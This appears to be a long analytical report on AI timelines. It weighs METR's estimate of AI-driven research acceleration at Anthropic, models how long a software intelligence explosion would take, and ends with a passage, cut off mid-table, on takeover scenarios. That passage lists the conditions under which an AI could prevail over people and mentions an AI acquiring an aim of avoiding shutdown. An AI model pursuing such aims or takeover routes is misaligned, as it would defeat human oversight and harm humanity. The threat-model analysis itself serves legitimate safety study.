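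Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the real case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can't see that evidence, so they can only judge how far to trust METR. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which counts in its favour because it was not confirming a view it already held. Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

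Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it does accept free use of their models. Fast progress might appeal to investors, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down at the time, so it isn't obvious which answer the company would have preferred.

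In one case, outsiders can compare a company's public account with its private one. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader would draw quite different conclusions from "not yet 2" and "about 2", although both describe the same number.

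METR's estimate of AI's contribution is the hardest part to check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A 1.9x speedup adds 0.9 to the normal pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would give a speedup of about 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues used the same speedup in their November forecast.

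### From faster progress to faster researchers

METR measured how fast the models improve. To predict what happens next, one also wants to know how much AI speeds up the people improving them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets from one to the other in three steps. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.)

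She begins by separating software from training compute. A model's capability depends on its *effective compute*, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers have found. Because the two multiply, their exponential growth rates add. Let *s* and *c* be the old growth rates of software and training compute, and let *m* be how many times faster software must now improve. If training compute grows as before and the total growth rate doubles, then

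*m* × *s* + *c* = 2 × (*s* + *c*), so *m* = 2 + *c*/*s*

*m* is 3 if software and training compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra settles on 2–3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

The ratio *c*/*s* is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change some estimates nearly tenfold. If software had contributed only half as much as training compute, *m* would be 4. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the measured gain comes from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. In that case, software and training compute are not really separate factors, and the equation is only a rough guide.

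The next step goes from software to labour. Researchers have ideas, but they need computing power for experiments to find out which ideas work. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard simple formula in economics for something that takes two inputs to produce:

rate of software progress = labour^*a* × experimental compute^(1 − *a*)

She treats the two inputs as about equally important, so *a* is 0.5. Quadrupling labour only doubles the rate, since the square root of 4 is 2. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of the acceleration in software, so a 2–3x acceleration takes 4–9x the labour.

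The squaring comes entirely from setting *a* to 0.5. Greenblatt uses 0.55, and other values give quite different answers:

| Weight on labour (*a*) | Labour needed for 2x software progress | Labour needed for 3x software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 | 3.5x | 7.4x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 9x |
| 0.4 | 5.7x | 15.6x |

The estimate depends on the form of the equation as well as the weight. Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. But if experiments are a stricter bottleneck, and extra ideas have to wait to be tested, no amount of labour would triple software progress. The acceleration that METR saw would then need another cause, most likely more chips for experiments.

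Cotra's last step updates the estimate to the present. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and working faster uses them up sooner. Anthropic used to compensate by hiring people and buying chips at a steady exponential rate. Sustaining a faster pace requires faster growth in labour, and since hiring has not sped up much, the uplift from AI must keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this growth, the uplift might now be about 10x, though she calls the number very uncertain.

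A 10x uplift here means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking in meetings, not that there are ten times as many researchers. Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The test is whether a company would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but did ten hours of work in every hour. When Anthropic reported 4x in the spring, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the company would pass even the 4x version of this test.

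### More chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed position within weeks. One reason, Tadepalli writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not *experimental* compute. The two are easy to confuse, but Denain and Wu explain that the final training run comes after a long and expensive search, in which a company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases.

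Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend. If Anthropic instead had twice as much as the trend implied, Greenblatt's model gives a 1.24x acceleration in overall progress with no help from AI. The labour needed would also fall from 5.3x to 3x, assuming software progress of 2.5x and Greenblatt's weight of 0.55.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that experimental compute almost certainly grew faster than trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more chips. If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and Anthropic also scales up experimental compute by a factor of *K*, progress speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which equals *K*. AI then gets 55% of the credit and the extra chips get 45%. Applying AI's 55% share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration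 to AI.

The next table combines this with the dispute over other developers' models. Its last column gives the labour speedup that would produce AI's part alone, using the same weight of 0.55 and assuming that software previously accounted for two thirds of progress.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share of it | Speedup due to AI | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.7x | 3.8x |
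| 1.9x | 44% | 1.4x | 2.3x |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.3x | 2.0x |
| 1.4x | 44% | 1.2x | 1.5x |

The labour figures are minimums because they leave out diminishing returns. In Tadepalli's earlier explainer, which included them, a speedup of about 1.6x required 7x the labour. The bottom row is close to what Greenblatt had expected before the assessment. Readers who accept both corrections have little reason to change their forecasts because of METR. Without either correction, the result is one that was very unlikely under Kokotajlo's August model.

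The best reply to Tadepalli is that a forecaster may not care whether the acceleration is credited to AI or to added chips. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI made it worthwhile to give its researchers more, AI still set off the acceleration, which will continue for as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

The argument also depends on chips staying about equally affordable as Anthropic adds them. If they get scarcer, the company will add fewer, and AI's share will go back up towards 80%. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This shows that Anthropic can get chips on an enormous scale. But this growth is already the trend, so doubling the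 experimental part relative to trend would require even faster growth, or diverting chips from training or paying customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates its compute. A long enough series of those reports might settle the matter.

### A speedup that OpenAI had first

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024) offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, since the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's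 models had no such speedup in 2024, but had one of about the same size in late 2025.

This would also help explain the 1.4x figure. If OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period, adding OpenAI's models makes the baseline faster and the measured acceleration after it smaller.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it would reply that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has lasted. But OpenAI's growth also stayed roughly constant after it sped up, presumably with little help from agents at first, so a lasting faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. METR may have had better reasons that were redacted. One test is whether Anthropic's index keeps rising in a straight line through 2027, as it should if the company got a one-time gain from reasoning models, or bends upwards,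 as it should if AI is speeding up its own development.

### Whether researchers are really that much faster

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the answers reached 12x in October 2026. Cotra notes that this fits her figure of 10x well, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Tadepalli adds that asking for a multiple may encourage large answers, since people who say 12x might hesitate to say that they had become 1,100% more productive.

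An experiment would be better, but running one has become hard. METR used to assign programming tasks at random, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. In early 2025 it found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust the results of the follow-up. METR had lost developers who did not want to work without AI, had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

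Tadepalli therefore considers what a speedup would imply. If AI made Anthropic's researchers 7x faster, the company should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing frontier AI. The first figure follows from the formula, under which losing a 7x speedup would slow software progress by a factor of 7^0.55, or 2.9, about as much as cutting experimental compute by 91%. The second fits an assumption that speed is worth far more than headcount because large teams coordinate badly. If working 7x faster is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people, losing AI is as bad as losing 48 of every 49 researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

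OpenAI asked its own researchers almost exactly this question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply a labour speedup of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be higher, but not by much.

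The close agreement between the two answers is hard to dismiss, but the comparison was with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 had already provided. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5x as fast as they were without AI, the total speedup over no AI is about 2x. For the total to reach 4x, GPT-5.2 would have to have made them 3x as fast. The survey also covered a different company, and researchers may have reasons unrelated to output for not wanting to trade away colleagues.

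The thought experiment about firing people is weaker than it looks, because the same formula gives odd results even for modest speedups. At 2x, it implies that the company should prefer losing three quarters of its researchers to losing AI. Many people who find a 2x speedup believable would balk at that, so at least some of the implausibility comes from the formula, which nobody has tested at staffing levels so far from normal.

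A labour speedup of 2x to 4x seems easier to defend than 7x or 12x. That range is enough for METR's main estimate only if diminishing returns have been mild or Anthropic has greatly increased its experimental compute.

### Google DeepMind's return

If better internal models kept a company ahead, a company that fell behind should find it very hard to catch up. Tadepalli had expected this to happen to Google DeepMind, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. Then DeepMind's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models did extremely well on benchmarks. Google's reported results on automating research also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic, so Tadepalli concludes that AI uplift probably doesn't yet decide which company leads.

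The comparison is weak evidence of the size of Anthropic's uplift, though. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can see which approaches worked, and DeepMind may have had help from AI as well. Tadepalli also concedes that DeepMind is probably still behind on internal models, the ones that would speed up research. DeepMind's return is better evidence against scenarios where the first company to automate research quickly leaves everyone else behind.

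### The 2025 criticism of the AI 2027 model

The *AI 2027* forecasters had been in a similar dispute the year before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its initial length.

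This makes the curve strangely insensitive to how good AI is today. If the threshold is a horizon of 2,000 hours, the curve takes 31 months to reach it from a horizon of one hour and 41 months from a horizon of one second. Starting with AI that is 3,600 times worse therefore adds only ten months. On an ordinary exponential with the same initial doubling time, it would add more than four years. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly.

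The authors accepted some of the criticism and replaced the model in December 2025. The new model's dates were later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. It kept an assumption about how quickly doubling times shorten, and its dates are still very sensitive to that assumption.

If METR is right about Anthropic, the speedup before full automation has been larger than the new model allowed, and the authors lowered an estimate they should have kept or raised. titotal's mathematical point holds either way. A critic can show that a model is unsound without showing whether its date is too early or too late, so the right response to good criticism is often to widen the range, not move the median.

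### Checks for any date

- Find out which milestone the date refers to. METR's assessment bears on how fast AI is automating AI research. Whether a superhuman AI researcher leads on to superintelligence is a separate question, and someone who doubts it can accept everything METR found.
- Write down the condition. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the head of the company that METR studied has asked for one.
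- Change one input at a time to the value that its best critic would choose, and see which change moves the date most. For Anthropic, counting other developers' models lowers the speedup due to AI about as much as giving extra chips their share of the credit.
- Ask who measured the input, who let them in, and whether anyone else could repeat the work. Staff polls, a company's own index and an outside evaluator's reading of that index can all trace back to the same few hundred people.
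- Take the spread from the different methods of analysis as well as from the confidence interval of the preferred one. METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x would exclude 1.4x, the figure it got by including everyone's models.

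## Estimating how long takeoff will last

The SAR's arrival would mark only the start of takeoff. Superintelligence could follow within months or take more than a decade. Most of that range comes from disagreement about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development on existing chips.

### The argument for a fast takeoff

The argument has four premises:

1. AI can do all of AI research, including choosing the experiments.
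2. A leading company can run enough of this AI to outnumber its human researchers many times over.
3. The AI researchers improve the software, so the same chips can then run more of them, or better ones.
4. New improvements get harder to find, but slowly enough for the growing workforce to more than make up for it.

AI that satisfies the first premise is roughly a SAR. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the SAR workforce by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a day of research work takes a model about 500,000. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that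 OpenAI stops serving customers and that a SAR needs about as much computing power as today's models. If a SAR needed a hundred times as much, OpenAI could still run 200,000.

A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, but better chips take years to design, make and install. Eth and Davidson conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the hardware never changed.

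The answer depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets out of a given chip. Let *r* be the number of times it doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the AI workforce, which gets through the research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

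| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 256 years |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, and infinitely many of them would fit into 10.2 months. That can't happen, so *r* has to fall or progress has to hit some other limit first. The formula can show that progress would start to accelerate, but not where the acceleration would stop.

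### What the estimates of *r* imply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates of *r* with a new one. The figures for language models and computer vision come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The chess figure comes from earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues. For the new estimate, Tadepalli compares the fall in the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of capability with the growth of research staff.

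| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running costs of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at the highest central estimate of *r* and five years at the lowest. The data behind these estimates could be wrong in either direction. Counts of language-model papers leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. If effort in those fields grew more slowly than in language modeling, the true *r* is higher. But companies were adding chips very quickly over the same period, and researchers may have credited software with gains that only the extra chips made possible. In that case, *r* would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

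Chan and colleagues work through an example based on averages from Ho and Whitfill, in which *r* is about 1.4 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. In the first twelve months, AI would make only about 17 months' worth of software progress at the old pace, but after about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast.

The example also relies on a second number, which is how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles. In the averages that Chan and colleagues use, it goes 2.6 times as fast. This seems too high, since larger teams usually duplicate some of each other's work. Keeping *r* the same and changing only this number gives:

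| Effect of doubling the number of researchers | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6x the pace | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 2x the pace | 0.82 | 23 months |
| 1.4x the pace | 0.91 | 44 months |

All three times could be too long, however, because the example starts at the recent pace of progress. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would presumably speed up progress immediately.

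Another weakness of these models is that they treat quantity as a substitute for quality. As Tadepalli notes, they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks.

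Capability easily passes Tadepalli's test, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, while efficiency barely passes at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both passed in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of growth rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grows 2.5x a year. The most direct of the four measurements behind that estimate gives 3.2x, which would raise efficiency's *r* from 1.07 to about 1.4.

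In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Their result depends on how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. One of them later agreed with a critic that this limit is far more uncertain than their simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts one method of estimating the limit. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), that method implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

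The limit on how many times AI efficiency can double has more effect on how capable AI becomes than on how long the explosion lasts. With *r* = 2 and a first doubling of three months, five doublings take 8.4 months and ten take 9.9 months. Raising the limit from five doublings to ten in a scenario therefore adds only about six weeks, but makes the final AI 32 times as efficient.

### Too few chips for experiments

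None of these estimates of *r* allows for a shortage of chips to test ideas on. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula from the discussion of Anthropic's speedup, extra researchers without extra chips count only in proportion to the weight on labour, so an explosion requires that weight times *r* to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put about two thirds of the weight on chips, and multiplying each estimate of *r* by the remaining third gives a result below 1. With Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, *r* must exceed 1.8, and the estimate for language models is just above that.

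Labour and chips may be even worse substitutes than that. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) examines a formula that economists use for inputs that complement each other. Its parameter ρ is zero in the Cobb-Douglas case and becomes more negative the more a shortage of one input limits what the other can contribute. If labour and chips have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of extremely capable AI researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). That is about 1,000-fold at ρ = −0.1, 30-fold at −0.2, fourfold at −0.5 and twofold at −1. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. A 30-fold limit would still allow ten years of software progress in four months, whereas a twofold limit would rule out anything like an explosion.

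Eth and Davidson reply that better software has historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If so, doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers, and the simple formula for *r* applies again. Takeoff could then be fast even without an explosion. Suppose *r* is 0.8, so progress keeps slowing down, but the new AI workforce makes the first doubling ten times as fast as recent ones. That first doubling takes two weeks instead of 4.5 months, and ten doublings take about eleven months.

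Takeoff lasts much longer if efficiency gains don't let the company run more useful experiments, and it already has so many AI researchers that its experiments can't keep them all busy, so adding more makes no difference. Even with *r* = 2, each doubling then takes 41% longer than the last, and ten doublings take almost three years if the first again takes two weeks. In this comparison, whether efficiency gains allow more useful experiments matters more than whether *r* is 0.8 or 2.

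Efficiency gains might not help, because researchers may have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models. If a company uses a third as many chips for research as for training, it can run only a third of a full-scale experiment in the time it takes to train a frontier model. Better software doesn't change this fraction, because it improves the experiment and the frontier model equally. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to determine whether efficiency gains would help by examining how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

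When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, chips and labour were good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58 (above 1, an explosion is plausible). When they counted frontier-scale experiments, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The study can't settle the matter, because it has only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the frontier-scale result, because it makes the number of such experiments constant.

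Some historical evidence supports the pessimistic version. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Forethought cites the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as a breakthrough that helps only at large scale. A million AI researchers limited to small experiments might therefore have dismissed it. But AI researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from small tests better than people can. For an explosion, they would have to keep getting better at this, because Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage, such as always being able to test at a thousandth of full scale, does not change the condition for an explosion.

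Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Full-scale tests would need about as much computing power as training a frontier model, so few organisations could run them.

If software progress stalled, AI could still speed up chip production. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe feedback loops in chip design and chip manufacturing as well as in software. The chip loops involve factories, so they would probably take years, which is close to the slow view that Cotra describes.

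### Waiting for training runs and laboratories

Some work takes time no matter how many researchers are available. For example, Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take ten months. If the company also has to retrain its models after every doubling, and retraining takes at least a month, the total rises to about 14 months. If retraining takes three months, no doubling can be shorter than that, and the total is 30 months, the same as if progress were not accelerating.

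The company could avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model after its main training run, or by combining several improvements in one run. More efficient training also shortens the time needed to reach a given level of capability. Nobody knows how much time these methods would save, so a scenario with a takeoff of two or three months should explain how the company trains each new generation.

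Physical experiments are harder to shorten. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. Even an agent with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as on a computer. Luuk built this result into the simulation by fixing the length of each test. A real superintelligence could run thousands of tests in parallel, design more informative ones or get more from old data, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

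In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development. AI research is mostly digital, so laboratory delays affect takeoff less than they affect what comes after it. For example, a scenario could have superintelligence arrive in 2028 and produce its first new drug in 2031.

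### From AI research to everything else

A SAR is superhuman at one job, while TED-AI has to match the best lawyers, managers and biologists as well. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually have doubts about the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's November forecast depends on that step being short.

The doubt is mostly about data. AI has improved quickly at mathematics and coding because a computer can grade millions of attempts. A computer can't grade hospital management or merger negotiations in the same way, because the results may take years to become clear and depend on much besides skill. A SAR can quickly test changes to its own design, but Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. They also cite a projection that the supply of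 internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028.

The main reply is that better ways of learning carry over between fields. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Both proved useful for much else. Computers can also grade some tests of general learning ability, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Kokotajlo similarly expects that once AI has automated its own research, it will fairly quickly stop needing far more data than people do.

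Patel also reports a study of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in anything else, so a SAR could presumably do it too. The study is good evidence about learning from text but weaker evidence about work that people learn on the job, since filtering can't recover knowledge that nobody wrote down.

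Cindy Wu objects that most of the work of making AGI lies in turning fuzzy goals into measures that AI can't game. Patel's measures partly address this objection, but someone still has to show that an AI that quickly learns new games will also quickly learn to run a company. Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Yet he says that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, can't replace his video editor. Another jump of the same size might also leave gaps in what AI can do.

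The definition of TED-AI allows three months of preparation, so an AI that could learn any remote job in three months would qualify. If an AI instead needed two years of practice in real workplaces, takeoff would be slow even if AI research had become a hundred times faster. A scenario should therefore include a separate estimate of how long the AI takes to learn these jobs and explain where it gets its experience.

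### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They agreed more than Patel had expected, and Erdil said their main difference was how much each believed in a software-only singularity. Erdil meant that the feedback loop would run for many orders of magnitude with fixed chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought this was 10–20% likely within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

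Kokotajlo thinks that AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. Erdil could mostly accept the first claim and still reach a much lower figure. As an invented example, suppose both gave an 80% chance of full automation before 2029. If Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion after that at 65% and Erdil put it at 25%, their overall estimates would be 52% and 20%. Evidence about experiments and data might narrow such a gap, but evidence about how much AI coding and research is already automated would hardly do so.

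Erdil's figure is less of an outlier than it looks. Davidson and Houlden take the idea of an explosion seriously, yet they gave only about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in under a year, even assuming full automation. But a much smaller explosion than the one Erdil described could still make takeoff fast. If three years of progress separate a SAR from superintelligence, compressing those three years into one is enough. Using Erdil's figure as the probability of a fast takeoff therefore assumes that the gap is closer to ten years of progress.

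Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different and that even the lower one is high enough to justify a serious plan. On either view, a set of scenarios should include a fast takeoff.

### Measuring takeoff by world output

A takeoff that is fast under one definition can be slow under another. Luuk quotes Nick Bostrom, who defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of superintelligence within weeks or less of a critical point. A six-month takeoff is not fast by either standard.

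Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by economic growth. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than any in economic history.

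A takeoff can be fast by AI capability but slow by Christiano's output-based definition, or the reverse. Suppose the SAR arrives in January 2028 and superintelligence six months later, but building factories takes time, so world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, then doubles again in 2036 alone. This takeoff is fast by capability but slow by output. Now suppose the SAR arrives on the same date, but superintelligence takes until 2034 and companies keep their best systems to themselves until then. Growth stays close to normal until 2035, when robots built to the AI's designs double world output. This takeoff is slow by capability, at six years, but fast by output.

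The choice of definition matters most when a writer uses someone else's probability estimate. If someone thinks Christiano's slow takeoff is 70% likely, readers can infer little from that about how long a company would have between its first SAR and superintelligence. Christiano's definition is more useful for asking whether the public and governments would see large economic changes before the fastest ones began.

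### Whether an early SAR makes a fast takeoff more likely

The AI Futures Project's model linked early coding automation with very fast takeoff. The modellers had partly added this link by hand, so the arguments for it matter more than the model's figures.

One argument is that if software improvements are easy to find, the SAR arrives early and *r* is also likely to be high. In Tadepalli's simulations, whether an explosion occurred depended mostly on how fast efficiency was growing, and an early SAR would be some evidence that it is growing quickly.

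If the SAR arrives later, the AI workforce will also have fewer efficiency improvements left to find. At Tadepalli's baseline rate of 2.5x a year, efficiency doubles between six and seven times in five years. If the SAR arrives in 2033 instead of 2028, human researchers will already have made those improvements with ordinary AI help.

A growing supply of chips, by contrast, would make takeoff faster. If the supply doubled every year, a company would have 32 times as many chips after five years, so it could run 32 times as many copies of a SAR, and more experiments to keep them busy. By then it might also have automated laboratories and capable robots, which would ease the shortage of real-world data.

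A late SAR could also mean that AI had lacked only one important ability, such as learning from a few examples, while becoming superhuman at everything else. Toby Ord's warning that AI may be missing abilities without anyone noticing makes this plausible. The AI would already be far ahead of people at most tasks when researchers supplied the missing ability, so takeoff could be very short.

A scenario writer who moves the SAR to a later date therefore needs a reason for the delay before choosing the length of takeoff.

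| Why the SAR is late | Likely effect on takeoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software improvements are hard to find | Slower | The same difficulty continues after automation |
| Companies can't get enough chips | Slower | Experiments remain scarce |
| AI lacks one important ability | Faster | Its other abilities are already superhuman |
| Research stops for a time while chip production continues | Faster | A larger AI workforce can start at once |

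The case for linking an early SAR with a fast takeoff seems stronger for dates within the next few years, because five more years of chips would help much less if software improvements had proved hard to find. The link is weaker for a SAR in 2040 or later, when the supply of chips could be hundreds of times larger and the reason for the delay would probably matter more than the date.

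## Moving the date in a takeover scenario

Superintelligence alone doesn't give an AI control over humanity's future. In most takeover scenarios, five conditions have to hold at the same time:

1. The AI could prevail over people who opposed it.
2. Its aims conflict with people's, and nobody corrects them.
3. It has enough computing power.
4. It can act in the physical world, through machines or through people who do what it wants.
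5. Neither people nor other AIs resist effectively.

A later date makes some of these conditions more likely and others less likely. Existing scenarios depend on them to different degrees, so the effect of moving the date varies with the kind of scenario.

### Seven takeover stories

Clarke and Martin compared seven well-known takeover stories and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI takes over or many do, and how the AI's aims go wrong. Developers may train the AI towards the wrong target, such as fewer *reported* crimes instead of fewer crimes (outer misalignment). Or the AI may pick up an unrelated aim during training, such as avoiding shutdown (inner misalignment).

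| Story | Speed | AIs | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | An AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, and nobody can stop it |
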